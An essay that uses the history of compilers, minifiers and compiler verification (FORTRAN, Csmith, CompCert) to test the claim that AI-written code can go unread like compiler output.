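# Code that people rarely read: compilers, transpilers and minified output as precedents for AI-written software

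## What compilers, transpilers and minifiers do, and the claim that AI models are like them

Compilers, transpilers and minifiers are programs that turn the code people write into other code, which computers run and people rarely read. Nearly all software passes through at least one of them. How they work was long a subject for specialists, but it has been debated more widely since language models began to write software, often faster than anyone can read it. Some programmers argue that people don't need to read the code a model writes, for the same reasons that working programmers don't inspect what their compilers produce. Others reply that a language model is not a compiler. Who is right depends a good deal on what the older tools guarantee, and on what replaced reading when people stopped reading those tools' output.

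### The terms

Source code is the form of a program that people write, read and change. OpenSSF's *Source code* (2025), an entry in the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary, uses the wording of a well-known free-software licence to define it as the preferred form of a work "for making modifications to it". This definition depends on how a file is used, so a legible file is not source code if the people who maintain the program change a different file and generate this one from it.

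A compiler translates source code into a lower-level form. Often this is object code, the machine instructions that one kind of processor carries out. Assembly language writes the same instructions as short words, one instruction per line, and programmers who talk about reading a compiler's output usually mean the assembly. Some compilers instead produce bytecode, compact instructions for a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a processor. The textbook chapter *Chunks of Bytecode*, from Crafting Interpreters, explains that bytecode is structured much like machine code but has a simpler instruction set than any real chip. Bytecode gets its name because in many formats an instruction takes up a single byte.

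A transpiler is a compiler whose output is in another programming language meant for people. The usual example is converting TypeScript to JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with added types, which specify what sort of value a variable may hold. Browsers can't run TypeScript directly, so a transpiler must convert it first. Minification makes web pages load faster by removing spaces and comments from code and shortening names, without changing what the code does. Obfuscated code can look much the same, but obfuscation is intended to make code hard to understand, while minification does so only as a side effect.

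A specification states what a program must do, in ordinary or formal language. In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. Google reviews essentially every change this way. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and code to produce more text, so it can write source code from instructions in ordinary language. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run the program and try again when a test fails.

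### One function in four forms

Take a web shop that has to add sales tax to its prices. In TypeScript the function might look like this:

```ts
// Adds sales tax to a price. A rate of 0.2 means 20 percent.
function addTax(price: number, rate: number): number {
  const tax = price * rate;
  return price + tax;
}
```

The first line is a comment meant only for people. Each `number` is a type, and types let the compiler catch some mistakes before the program runs. If another part of the shop passes the price as text, as in `addTax("10", 0.2)`, the compiler reports an error. Plain JavaScript would run the call and return "102", because a plus sign joins values when one of them is text.

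The compiler then writes an ordinary JavaScript file:

```js
// Adds sales tax to a price. A rate of 0.2 means 20 percent.
function addTax(price, rate) {
    const tax = price * rate;
    return price + tax;
}
```

The compiler has removed only the types. The comment, names and structure remain, so a programmer could maintain the shop from this file if the original disappeared. According to *The Basics*, a page of the TypeScript handbook, the compiler is meant to produce clean code like a person would write, and type annotations never change what the program does when it runs. Comments stay unless the programmer turns on the *removeComments* option. For projects that must support very old browsers, the compiler can also rewrite newer syntax into older syntax, such as changing `const` to `var`. By default, it writes the JavaScript file even when it finds type errors, because TypeScript's designers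 believe the programmer often knows better than the compiler.

Before the shop publishes the page, a minifier such as Terser reduces the function to one line:

```js
function addTax(n,a){return n+n*a}
```

More is lost here. Terser removed the comment, the line breaks and the names `price` and `rate`. Because the code used `tax` only once, Terser also dropped that variable and put the multiplication directly in the return statement. It kept the function's name because by default it leaves top-level names alone, since other files may call them. A reader can still see that the function multiplies two numbers and adds the product to the first, but would have no idea why without the name `addTax`. In a test on Terser's *Miscellaneous* page, minification shrank d3, a library for drawing charts, from 451,131 bytes to 212,046. Removing whitespace and shortening names accounted for nearly all of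 the reduction.

The customer's browser does the next translation. Chrome runs JavaScript with an engine called V8, whose interpreter, Ignition, works from bytecode. For the minified function the bytecode comes to four instructions, leaving out some index numbers that V8 uses to collect statistics for later optimisation:

```
Ldar a1    // accumulator = second argument (the rate)
Mul a0     // accumulator = first argument * accumulator
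Add a0     // accumulator = first argument + accumulator
Return     // give back the accumulator
```

The notes on the right are for the reader, and V8 doesn't store them. `a0` and `a1` stand for the function's first and second arguments, whatever the source called them. Their resemblance to the minified name `a` is a coincidence. The accumulator is a storage slot that many instructions read or write without naming it, which keeps them short, according to V8's *Ignition* documentation. *V8 Ignition 解释器的内部实现探究* (2025), a Chinese-language study of the interpreter, gives a very similar listing for a function that adds its two arguments: `Ldar a1`, `Add a0`, `Return`.

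The instructions no longer contain even the shortened parameter names, and the formula has become a list of steps that perform the same arithmetic. Hinkel, in *Understanding V8's Bytecode*, calls the format easy to read once one knows a few basic concepts. That is true for four lines, but reading the bytecode for a whole web shop would be very tedious. If code runs often, V8 also compiles its bytecode into machine code for the processor.

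### A faithful translation can be of the wrong program

For a price of 10 and a rate of 0.2, all four forms return 12. They ought to agree on every other input as well. LMU's *Introduction to Compilers*, a set of university course notes, builds this into the definition of a translator, which takes a program P and produces a program Q in another language such that

$$\forall x.\; P(x) = Q(x)$$

or in words, for every input x the two programs give the same result. The name for this property is semantic preservation. A slightly looser wording is more accurate: the translated code does only what the source code allows. The looser wording matters because some languages leave choices open. C, for instance, does not fix the order in which a program works out the arguments of a function call, so a compiler may pick any order and still be faithful. Researchers have turned the idea into a formal theorem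 and proved it for a working compiler, but the informal version is enough to show where the guarantee ends.

The guarantee that minified code will behave like the original can carry conditions. Terser's documentation lists assumptions about the code it processes, including that a program does not depend on the text of its own functions. JavaScript lets a program read that text, so a program that did so would find `n` and `a` where the programmer had written `price` and `rate`, and might behave differently after minification. An optional setting that shortens the names of object properties is riskier, and its instructions open with a warning, in capitals, that it will break the user's code.

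The guarantee also covers only what the language counts as behaviour. Cryptographers want code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, since an attacker who can time the program might otherwise learn something about the key. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, points out that most languages give them no way to ask for this. A compiler can therefore speed up such code in a way that makes its timing depend on the key, and still preserve everything the source expresses.

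Even a perfect translation would not ensure that the function does what the shop needs. If the shop's staff enter the tax rate as 20, meaning 20 percent, where the function expects 0.2, an item priced at 10 dollars comes to 210. The types are correct, since 20 is a number, and all four forms return 210. The shop may also have to charge whole cents. At the correct rate, the function returns 11.988 for an item priced at 9.99, and so does every translation, because the original code doesn't round the result.

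Arguments about AI-written code often confuse whether the output matches the source with whether the source does what people want. A compiler's guarantee covers only the first. Trail of Bits writes that compilers "don't try to prove your program correct; they just faithfully translate it". Type checking does catch some mistakes of the second kind. In an example from the TypeScript handbook, the author of a coin-flip function forgets the parentheses after `Math.random`, so the code compares the function itself with 0.5, and the compiler reports an error. It can detect this mistake because the source contradicts itself. It can't check the rule about whole cents, because that rule is in a specification or somebody's head and is never given to the compiler.

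People deal with the second question by testing the program and reading its source, such as in code review. A programmer who stops reading compiler output no longer checks the translation by eye but still reads the source.

### The compiler analogy

Haldar made the comparison early, in *LLMs are compilers*, an essay whose latest examples date from February 2023. Haldar argued that a language model translates English into a language such as C++ or Java, much as a compiler translates such a language into machine code. Good compilers had made skill in assembly programming irrelevant, and Haldar saw a similar transition under way. Copilot, an early coding assistant, had solved half of a set of first-year exercises straight away and 60 percent of the rest once somebody reworded the problem, which was modest evidence by later standards. Haldar also noted that rather than debug wrong code from such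 tools, developers tended to change the prompt until the result worked, or start again by hand. Haldar conceded that models still made mistakes, but predicted that they would sooner or later be as reliable as compilers.

By mid-2025 the comparison was common. *I still care about the code* (2025), an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks that argues against it, describes hearing repeatedly that code would become like assembly, which nobody looks at. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith wrote that the agents "are the new compilers, and prompting them is the new programming". Reece (2026) quotes his post in *Read the code* and disagrees with it.

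*Coding agents as the new compilers* (Dash, February 2026) states the claim more fully. Dash remembers older programmers who at first checked the assembly code their tools produced, to see whether they liked it, but stopped as they learned to trust the tools. The same thing may now be happening one level up. Dash says a team has to define how the code should work, give the agents enough context, pay for enough redundant attempts to absorb failures, and enforce tests, including tests by a named person who answers for them. Software can then come out of the system much as bytecode comes out of a compiler, "with no direct inspection" by the people who direct the work.

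As a numbered argument, the compiler analogy runs as follows.

1. People once read the output of their compilers.
2. They stopped, and this proved safe.
3. AI-written code is the next layer of the same kind: it stands to people's instructions as machine code stands to source code.
4. So people can stop reading AI-written code too.

Haldar and Dash make slightly different versions of the argument. Haldar's third premise is partly a forecast, because the reliability it assumes had not yet been achieved. Dash's conclusion depends on the specifications and the tests, so it does not apply to a team that skips them.

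The first premise is a matter of history. The second needs testing, because "proved safe" is ambiguous. It could mean that compilers rarely made mistakes, or that other checks caught the mistakes that readers used to catch. Each meaning sets a different standard for a new tool whose output people hope to leave unread. Dash's recollection does not settle which meaning is right, because the C programmers in that account stopped checking whether the output was as fast as it could be, which is a separate question from whether it was correct.

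The third premise would be literally true only if the instructions became the source code, which people keep, change and use to generate the rest. Dash accepts this and expects files of ordinary prose to replace programming languages. Critics such as Reece object that compilers are deterministic (the same input gives the same output) and language models are not.

Some researchers use language models as parts of actual compilers, which is different from claiming that AI models are like compilers. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 159 studies of this and related work. In the most cautious design it describes, the model only picks from a list of transformations predefined by engineers, so any valid pick yields valid code, whereas an agent that builds a web shop from a paragraph of English has no such list.

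AI-written code resembles compiler output in that a person states something at a higher level and a machine fills in the lower level. But programmers didn't leave compiler output unread merely because it was lower-level. The resemblance justifies leaving AI-written code unread only if that code shares whatever made machine code safe to ignore. Finding out what that was means going back to the programmers who first ignored it.

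## The first FORTRAN compiler and how programmers stopped reading machine code

Grace Hopper wrote her first compiler, A-0, between October 1951 and May 1952. Programmers on the UNIVAC I, an early commercial computer, had been reusing short routines by copying them by hand into each new program and adding a fixed number to every address inside. Hopper (1978), in *Keynote Address*, remembered them as "lousy adders" and lousy copyists, who might turn a B into a 13. A-0 found each routine in a library by a short call word, copied it and corrected the addresses. Hopper made no real attempt to have it produce fast code.

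People in the field kept telling Hopper that a computer could not write a program. She took 200 copies of a paper on A-0 to a conference in 1952 and brought about 100 of them home. The case for trusting A-0 was that the routines it joined already worked and that A-0 itself worked, as far as testing could show. The programmer could then make only major mistakes in logic. By that argument, nobody had to read the assembled program, because they could trust the routines and A-0.

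### Doubts about speed

In late 1953, John Backus of IBM proposed a more ambitious system called FORTRAN, short for formula translating system. Scientists would write formulas much as they did on paper, and FORTRAN would translate them into machine code for IBM's next large computer, the 704. Saving money was a large part of the reason. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) wrote that a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and that programming and debugging could account for three-quarters of the cost of running the computer.

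When Backus and two colleagues visited customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most doubted their claims about FORTRAN, especially about its speed. Existing systems of this kind made a computer run five or ten times slower. Those systems spent most of their time on floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractional numbers), which the older machines did in software, so the delay from clumsy loops went unnoticed. The 704 had circuits for this arithmetic and did it about ten times faster, which made the delay noticeable. Customers had also heard promoters credit earlier systems with almost human abilities, then found them awkward and full of exceptions. In *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus told a conference in 1978 that the customers' scepticism was not really unreasonable.

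The team therefore set a standard for speed. Backus thought customers might well reject FORTRAN if it turned an ordinary scientific program into machine code that ran only half as fast as a hand-written version. The correctness of the machine code hardly comes up in these accounts of the scepticism.

### How the compiler competed with hand-written code

Much of the work went into loops over tables of numbers. Suppose a table A has 20 rows and the computer stores it column by column. In simplified form, the entry in row I and column J sits at

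$$\text{address}(I,J) = \text{address}(1,1) + (I-1) + 20\,(J-1)$$

A simple compiler would produce code that calculates each array address from scratch, including the multiplication. A good programmer would notice that when a loop moves along a row, with J going up by one, it only has to add 20 to the previous address. The FORTRAN compiler analysed the whole program to find places where it could do the same. It also moved calculations out of loops when they didn't need repeating.

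The 704 had only three index registers, the fast storage slots that programs used to step through tables. One part of the compiler wrote code as if the machine had an unlimited number of them. Another part then simulated the program, choosing at random which way each branch would go, to estimate how often each stretch of code would run. The next part assigned the three real registers so that most of the extra loading and storing happened in code that seldom ran. According to Backus, no other compiler handled loops as well until the middle and late 1960s.

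The address shortcut applied only in loops written with FORTRAN's DO statement. Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, explained that the team wanted users to know which loops would compile to efficient code. Programmers who kept to DO statements could therefore expect fast machine code without reading it.

### The comparisons

The compiler went out to all 704 installations in April 1957, more than two years after the team had told customers it was about six months from completion. Two months earlier, *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) had described one job done with it. After a one-day course, a programmer wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but the programmer found the mistake by studying them, without tracing the machine's steps or printing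 out its memory, then corrected one FORTRAN statement and recompiled. The programmer estimated that writing the job by hand might have taken three days plus debugging, and that the program would not have run appreciably faster.

Backus and colleagues conceded that one job, picked by a system's own makers, is seldom a good measure. Customers supplied better evidence. In *Automatic Programming*, Backus (1958) drew on careful cost records from the Service Bureau Corporation, which did a lot of contract programming. He reported that a debugged machine instruction cost about a quarter as much through FORTRAN as in assembly language, and that the two kinds of program were about equally long. Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, gave similar figures for General Motors' research laboratories, where FORTRAN cut programming effort by a factor of between 5 and 10, and overall cost, including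 computer time, by 2½ to 1.

These figures measure labour and money, not speed, which the sceptics cared about most. In 1958 Backus reported that users had found compiled programs about as fast as hand-written ones, but he gave no timings. The claim is still believable, because customers were paying for the machine time and had reason to complain if programs ran slowly. When someone at a 1978 conference asked why the doubters had changed their minds so quickly, Backus said it was mainly because of economics (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

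### What early users did with the machine code

Programmers read the machine code that the FORTRAN compiler produced at least some of the time, and the first to do so were the people who wrote the compiler. By late summer 1956 they were getting fragments of compiled programs. Backus recalled that the code was sometimes so unlike the source that they thought the compiler had made an error, until they studied the program carefully and realised it was correct.

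Customers did much the same a year later. Ryckman called it "great sport" at General Motors to scan the machine code and "either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity". Backus and Heising wrote that the computing community "inspected the object programs, found them acceptable", and slowly made more use of the system. The compiler's designers had planned for such readers by having it produce the program in assembly form on request, so that a programmer could alter it before running it.

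Programmers took up FORTRAN fairly quickly. By the end of 1957, eight months after the compiler arrived, FORTRAN accounted for 40 percent of the workload on General Motors' 704. A survey of 26 installations in April 1958 found that over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems.

### How reading faded

Nobody seems to have recorded when programmers stopped inspecting the compiler's output, and the timing probably varied from place to place, but the reasons are easier to trace.

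Good optimisation removed programmers' main reason to read machine code and also made it harder to read. Backus and colleagues noted that many instructions in a compiled program did not correspond to any particular FORTRAN statement. The same DO statement might produce no instructions in one program and several scattered groups in another, so a reader could no longer compare the source and the machine code line by line.

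Ryckman said that people at General Motors used the time FORTRAN saved them to write larger and more complex programs, which soon made comparisons with hand-written code impossible. In 1958 two IBM researchers were writing a program to prove geometry theorems, and Backus expected it to reach about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people who used FORTRAN for such programs felt they could hardly have written them if they had also had to deal with machine code.

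Programmers began debugging in the source code instead of the machine code. Backus and colleagues stated the principle in 1957 that the programmer only needs a correct FORTRAN program, and that errors in the compiler are handled by separate procedures. To find a mistake, the programmer added PRINT statements to the source and compared the printed values with known ones. Later compilers could also record which source line each instruction came from, so that a debugger, a tool for pausing a running program, could show source code while the processor ran machine code.

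Users reported many compiler errors at first. Hal Stern, a member of Backus's team, took telegrams, letters and phone calls from all over the country and passed each problem to whoever had written that part of the compiler. He then sent correction cards to every installation, so an error found by one customer was fixed for all of them.

Standards and shared tests came later. In the late 1960s the US Navy, which owned many makes of computer and wanted programs to give the same results on all of them, brought Hopper back to work on COBOL, a language for business programs. This work produced a set of test programs that checked each COBOL compiler against the published standard. A similar set for FORTRAN existed by 1978. FORTRAN got its first American standard in 1966, but compilers continued to differ. In *FORTRAN*, a post on the Unix Heritage Society's mailing list, a programmer remembered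 one that failed on any program beginning with more than fifty comment lines. The programmer's colleague Barbara Ryder wrote PFORT, which checked that a program used only the parts of the language that worked on six major manufacturers' compilers. PFORT examined source code, so programmers didn't have to try a program on each machine to find incompatibilities.

Later accounts simplify this history. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, writes that a 1958 survey found over half of the code running on IBM computers to be FORTRAN's output. Backus's figure covered only the 704, some 66 machines, and came from usage reports. By then, some 265 installations of a smaller IBM computer, the 650, had asked for a FORTRAN translator, but Backus didn't know how much they used it. Haldar also says that compilers handled the low-level details "flawlessly", but Ryckman remembered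 many translation errors, and Backus's team spent months working on bugs customers reported.

Those errors matter for the second premise of the compiler analogy, that people stopped reading compiler output and this proved safe. At first, the compiler made mistakes too often for its accuracy alone to explain this safety, which came more from how people used and maintained it. Programmers compared results with known values, thousands of runs exposed the same compiler's faults, and one group repaired them for everybody. Early readers of the output also helped, because their inspections were part of the evidence others came to rely on. The history is still less reassuring than the premise implies, because some of the protection arrived a decade or more after people began to depend on compilers. Part of the risk went unchecked for years, in a period when far less depended on software.

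### Who still reads compiler output

Some performance engineers still read the machine code of the few functions where a program spends most of its time, to check whether the compiler has made the optimisations they hoped for. Many use Compiler Explorer, a website that Matt Godbolt started in 2012. The user types source code into one pane and sees the assembly in another, with matching colours linking each line to its instructions, and can switch between compilers and versions to compare their output. A C version of the web shop's `addTax` function compiles for an ordinary PC to three instructions, which take seconds to read: multiply, add, return. People use the site for fragments of this sort, and reviewing a whole program this way would be impractical.

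Cryptographers read machine code to check that its timing doesn't leak information about a secret key. They have to check the compiled version because it may contain a branch that depends on the key even when the source looks safe. People who investigate crashes read machine code when they have little else to work from. A crash report may contain only a memory address and the contents of the registers, and the source may be missing or, after optimisation, hard to match to the machine code.

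For most code, even experts don't bother with assembly. The usual explanation, that compilers now write better assembly than people do, is only partly true. Suppose a program stores numbers in a large, half-empty table and then adds them up in the order it stored them, which means jumping around in memory. Floating-point sums can change slightly when the order changes, so a compiler normally has to keep the order in the source. A programmer who knows that the difference doesn't matter can add the numbers in the order they sit in memory, and the program may run many times faster.

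A better explanation for the decline of hand-written assembly may be that it is hard to combine with generated code. A programmer who improves the compiler's output by hand loses the change at the next compilation. A function kept in assembly has to be maintained separately for each kind of processor. Most people instead rewrite the source until the compiler produces better code.

FORTRAN III, which about 20 installations used from the winter of 1958–59, let programmers put machine instructions between FORTRAN statements. Backus wrote that this tied the system to the IBM 704 and ensured that the two would disappear together. Mixing hand-written and compiled code worked better when they were kept in separate routines. From FORTRAN II onwards, a program could call a separate routine whether a person or the compiler had produced its machine code, and programmers still use hand-written assembly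 in much that way.

This explanation fits AI-written code less well. If a team regenerated the whole program from a written specification, the next run could wipe out a repair made by hand, just as recompiling does. But coding agents can also edit existing files, and people can edit the same files in the same language. Hand-written and AI-written code therefore mix easily, which mostly removes the inconvenience that helped drive people away from machine code.

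## Compiler errors and the compiler proved correct

Compilers have improved a great deal since 1957, but they still make mistakes. Version 8.04.1 of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, came with a copy of the C compiler GCC that mistranslated a simple function. The function checked whether 1 is greater than 255, and the machine code returned true. The source was correct and the compiler gave no warning, so a careful reviewer of the source would have approved it. Programmers call this error a miscompilation, and it is the main risk people take when they leave compiler output unread.

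### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported that mistake and several hundred others in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They had built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Each program does pointless arithmetic and prints a checksum, a single number that depends on the final values of its variables. Nobody knows the correct checksum beforehand, so the testers compile the same program with several compilers and compare the checksums. If they differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers, it is usually the one that disagrees with the rest. Two compilers could make the same mistake and make a correct one look wrong, but the team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

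The hard part was generating random programs that have only one correct result. The C standard of the time left 52 choices to the compiler and listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, for which it set no requirements. Two correct compilers can produce different results from a program that involves any of these. Csmith therefore analyses the code it generates as it goes, and discards or guards anything risky.

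Over three years the team tested 11 compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler, including several that companies routinely used for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. The commercial ones failed within a few hours. GCC had 79 of the bugs, and its developers gave 25 of those their highest priority, which holds up a release. LLVM, the other main open-source compiler, had 202. Of the GCC and LLVM bugs, 23 appeared even with optimisation turned off, which is a common precaution.

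One LLVM bug came from a faulty check in an optimisation. A compiler can shorten the test "x equals 3, or x is less than 5" to "x is less than 5", because 3 is less than 5. It first has to check that the first number is smaller than the second. For "x equals 0, or x is less than −3", LLVM compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, which can't be negative, so it treated −3 as a huge positive number. It then dropped the first half, and the compiled test was false when x was 0, though it should have been true. Applying a sound optimisation where it wasn't valid was the most common cause of the wrong code that the team examined.

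Yang and colleagues also measured how often compilers produce wrong code, by running a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM. The newest LLVM they tried miscompiled about 2 programs per million and the newest GCC about 54, whereas one earlier LLVM release miscompiled more than 7 percent. The low rates make the newest versions look somewhat more reliable than they were, because their developers had already fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found. Random programs are also much stranger than the code people write. Still, some of the bugs that Csmith found did affect ordinary users. At least eight times, a compiler's developers marked someone else's report of wrong code as a duplicate of one from the Csmith team.

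More recent tests still find errors. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, had a language model rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects, including Linux, as small self-contained pieces. They kept about half a million that worked and joined them into large programs. They reported 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, of which 58 were new and 30 were miscompilations, and the developers had fixed 56 by publication. One of the GCC errors dated from 2006 or earlier. But when Ni and Li compiled functions from the collection one at a time, at an average of about 30 lines each, they found no errors. The errors seem to need an unusual combination of features, which a large program is more likely to contain than a single function.

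*FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported another 122 bugs in the same two compilers after 72 hours of testing, and developers confirmed 106 of them. The tool looks only for crashes. A crashed compiler produces no program, so the user at least knows that something went wrong.

### Why most compiler errors come to light

Testing a program also tests the compiler that translated it. If a test fails and the source looks right, the programmer may eventually suspect the compiler. The same source and settings will normally produce the same wrong code, so the programmer can cut the program down to a few lines that still trigger the error and send those to the compiler's developers. A single fix then reaches everyone who installs the new version, much as it reached FORTRAN's users when Hal Stern mailed them correction cards. Yang and colleagues found that LLVM's developers usually fixed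 a reported bug within a week and often within hours.

Two details in the Csmith study suggest how much this shared use matters. Yang and colleagues found TCC, a small C compiler, much buggier than GCC and LLVM even though it does very little optimisation, perhaps partly because GCC and LLVM are more heavily used. And the error with 1 and 255 occurred only in Ubuntu's heavily modified copy of GCC, which presumably had fewer users to notice it than the standard version.

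Shared use of a compiler exposes the errors that ordinary programs trigger. Rare errors can go unnoticed for a long time, as the bug from 2006 shows, and some programmers who find one never report it and just switch off optimisation for the affected file. Shared use also offers little protection against someone who looks for an error to exploit. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes testing the compilers inside graphics drivers, which translate the small programs that draw images on a screen. Donaldson's team found bugs affecting every combination of graphics chip and driver they tried. One bug allowed a malicious web page, opened in Chrome on a Samsung Galaxy S6, to capture the contents of other browser tabs. Millions of people could own such a phone without ever loading a page that triggered the fault. A deliberately altered compiler is even harder to catch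 through shared use, because whoever alters it can make sure that it compiles ordinary programs correctly.

Programmers can leave GCC's output unread partly because many other people have already tested GCC by compiling their own programs with it. A compiler that only one team used would not deserve the same trust, however skilled the team that wrote it.

### How CompCert works

A few researchers wanted a stronger guarantee than testing can give. CompCert is a C compiler that comes with a mathematical proof that its translations are faithful. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, describe it as a chain of 20 passes, each making one limited change to the program. Between the C source and the machine code, the program goes through 11 intermediate languages, each a little closer to the processor than the last.

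The work falls into four phases:

1. The parser reads the text of the program and works out its structure.
2. The front end settles whatever C leaves open or implicit. It picks an order for the steps of each calculation and writes out every conversion between kinds of number.
3. The back end optimises the program and turns it into assembly instructions. It also decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers, the same problem that the FORTRAN team faced with three index registers.
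4. CompCert prints the assembly, and an ordinary assembler and linker turn it into a file that the computer can run.

To prove anything about the passes, the researchers first had to define exactly what a program does in each language in the chain, from C down to assembly. They wrote a set of rules for each language. Given a program's current state (the contents of its memory, the values of its variables and the point it has reached), the rules determine which states can come next. A behaviour is everything an outsider could observe in one complete run: whether the program finishes, stops with an error or runs forever, and what it reads and writes on the way. It doesn't include the program's internal calculations or the time they take.

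Write Beh(P) for the set of all behaviours that program P can have. Let S be the source program and C the compiled one (here C stands for the program and not the language). If S has no undefined behaviour and CompCert compiles it without reporting an error, then

$$\text{Beh}(C) \subseteq \text{Beh}(S)$$

This is semantic preservation in symbols: everything the compiled program can do is something the source allows.

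The two sets need not be equal. Suppose a program adds the results of two functions, the first of which prints the letter f and the second the letter g. C allows either function to be called first, so Beh(S) contains both "fg" and "gf". CompCert always calls the second function first, so Beh(C) contains only "gf". The translation is still faithful, because C does not guarantee that the program will print "fg".

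The theorem applies only when the compiler reports no error, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it but be useless. Evidence that CompCert accepts real programs has to come from practice. Airbus, for example, has used it to compile an entire flight control program, producing about 4 megabytes of assembly.

### How the proof works

Leroy and colleagues proved each pass correct separately. For a pass that replaces 2 + 3 with 5, for example, they defined when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one, for instance when all the variables have the same values. They then showed that if the two programs start in matching states, a step of one corresponds to some number of steps of the other, with the same input and output, and leads to matching states again. The two programs therefore stay in agreement for as long as they run. The researchers call this a simulation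 diagram, and they proved 15 of them, one for every pass in the front end and back end.

Joining the results is simple. If P₀ is the program that enters the front end and P₁₅ is the assembly that leaves the back end, then

$$\text{Beh}(P_{15}) \subseteq \text{Beh}(P_{14}) \subseteq \dots \subseteq \text{Beh}(P_0)$$

and so the last program does only what the first allows.

The proof has far too many cases for anyone to check by hand. The researchers wrote it in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof and rejects any that doesn't follow. By 2016 the proof came to 100,000 lines and had taken six person-years. Donaldson describes what seems to be an earlier version, with about 6,000 lines for the compiler and 32,000 for the proof. Very few people will ever read the proof, and they don't need to, because Coq checks it. According to *Certified Compilation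 in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), the check runs again every time somebody builds CompCert from its source.

Yang and colleagues independently tested CompCert with Csmith, using about six years of processor time. They found no errors in its middle stages, where most optimisation happens, although they had found some there in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

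### What the proof leaves out

Csmith found errors in earlier versions of CompCert, all outside what the proof covered. Six were in a part of the front end that nobody had yet proved correct. One of these made CompCert 1.6 incorrectly compare −1 with a true-or-false value, because it mishandled negative numbers in a similar way to LLVM. After the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

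Two other bugs are more instructive because the proof did cover the code involved. CompCert sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The researchers' formal description of the processor omitted this limit, so they had proved the compiler correct for a machine slightly different from the real one. No wrong program resulted, because the assembler rejected the oversized numbers.

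Leroy and colleagues list what the proof does not cover. It does not show that the formal descriptions of C and the processor are right. It covers only some of the parsing phase and stops at assembly, so an error in the assembler or linker could still make the final program wrong. Coq translates CompCert into another language, OCaml, whose own compiler then produces the machine code, and nobody has proved either of those tools correct in the same way. Leroy and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for most of these gaps. This is reasonable because the remaining parts are mostly simpler than an optimiser, but even users of a proved compiler therefore depend on tests.

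CompCert also has practical drawbacks. On two of the three kinds of processor it supported in 2016, the programs it compiled ran at least twice as fast as those GCC compiled without optimisation, but about 20 percent slower than those GCC compiled at the highest optimisation setting tested. It also does not accept quite all of C. Aircraft and nuclear projects have used it despite these drawbacks, but most programmers elsewhere have stayed with GCC and LLVM.

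### A safety check that the compiler deleted

The theorem also assumes that the source has no undefined behaviour, a demanding condition in C. *Structure of CompCert*, from AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler, warns that the proof does not cover programs that violate this condition. For example, if a program writes to a third entry in a two-entry table, CompCert is allowed to produce code that overwrites whatever lies next in memory. That might be unused space or the address to which the program is about to return, in which case anything could happen. CompCert is also allowed to leave out the faulty instruction if the program never uses the table again.

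The best-known example of the trouble this causes comes from Linux. In 2009 the driver for a kind of virtual network device contained these lines:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;  // fetch a value from the place tun points to
if (!tun)                   // does tun point to nothing?
    return POLLERR;         // then stop and report an error
```

Here `tun` is a pointer, a variable that holds the address of something in memory. A null pointer holds the address zero and points to nothing. The programmer wrote a check for a null `tun`, but put it one line too late. Fetching a value through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so GCC was allowed to assume that it never happens. Under that assumption, `tun` can't be null once the first line has run, so GCC removed the redundant check to save time.

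The mistake would normally have mattered little, because fetching from address zero crashes a program. But on some systems an attacker could place their own data at address zero. The first line then succeeded, and because GCC had removed the check that should have stopped the driver, Linux carried on working with the attacker's data. A security researcher published an attack that took full control of a computer this way. Linux's developers moved the check above the first line and began compiling Linux with an option that makes GCC keep such checks.

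GCC had followed the C standard, and a compiler with a proof like CompCert's would have been allowed to do the same. The programmer was still surprised, because the source contained a check. Yang and colleagues mention a similar case in Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted code safely in a browser. A routine cleanup of the source left an expression that shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined, and the compiler turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

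Compilers use these assumptions to make programs faster. If a compiler may assume that adding 1 to a number never exceeds the largest value the computer can store, it can replace the test "x + 1 is greater than x" with "true". Yang and colleagues found that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all did this, although on the same machines adding 1 to the largest number gave the smallest.

In both security cases, someone reading the machine code could have seen that the check was missing, but someone reading only the source could easily have felt reassured by it. Programmers use tools that look for undefined behaviour in the source or report it when a test triggers it, and hardly anybody has gone back to reading machine code. One such tool, Astrée, sold by AbsInt, can prove that a program contains none of the errors it looks for, though it raises some false alarms. These tools help establish the condition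 on which the theorem depends.

### Checking each translation

Changing a compiler that has been proved correct takes a lot of work, because the proof has to be updated too. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers proved correct in a similar way to CompCert. When they added one feature, updating the proof took about a person-year. This is a serious obstacle for compilers, which change constantly.

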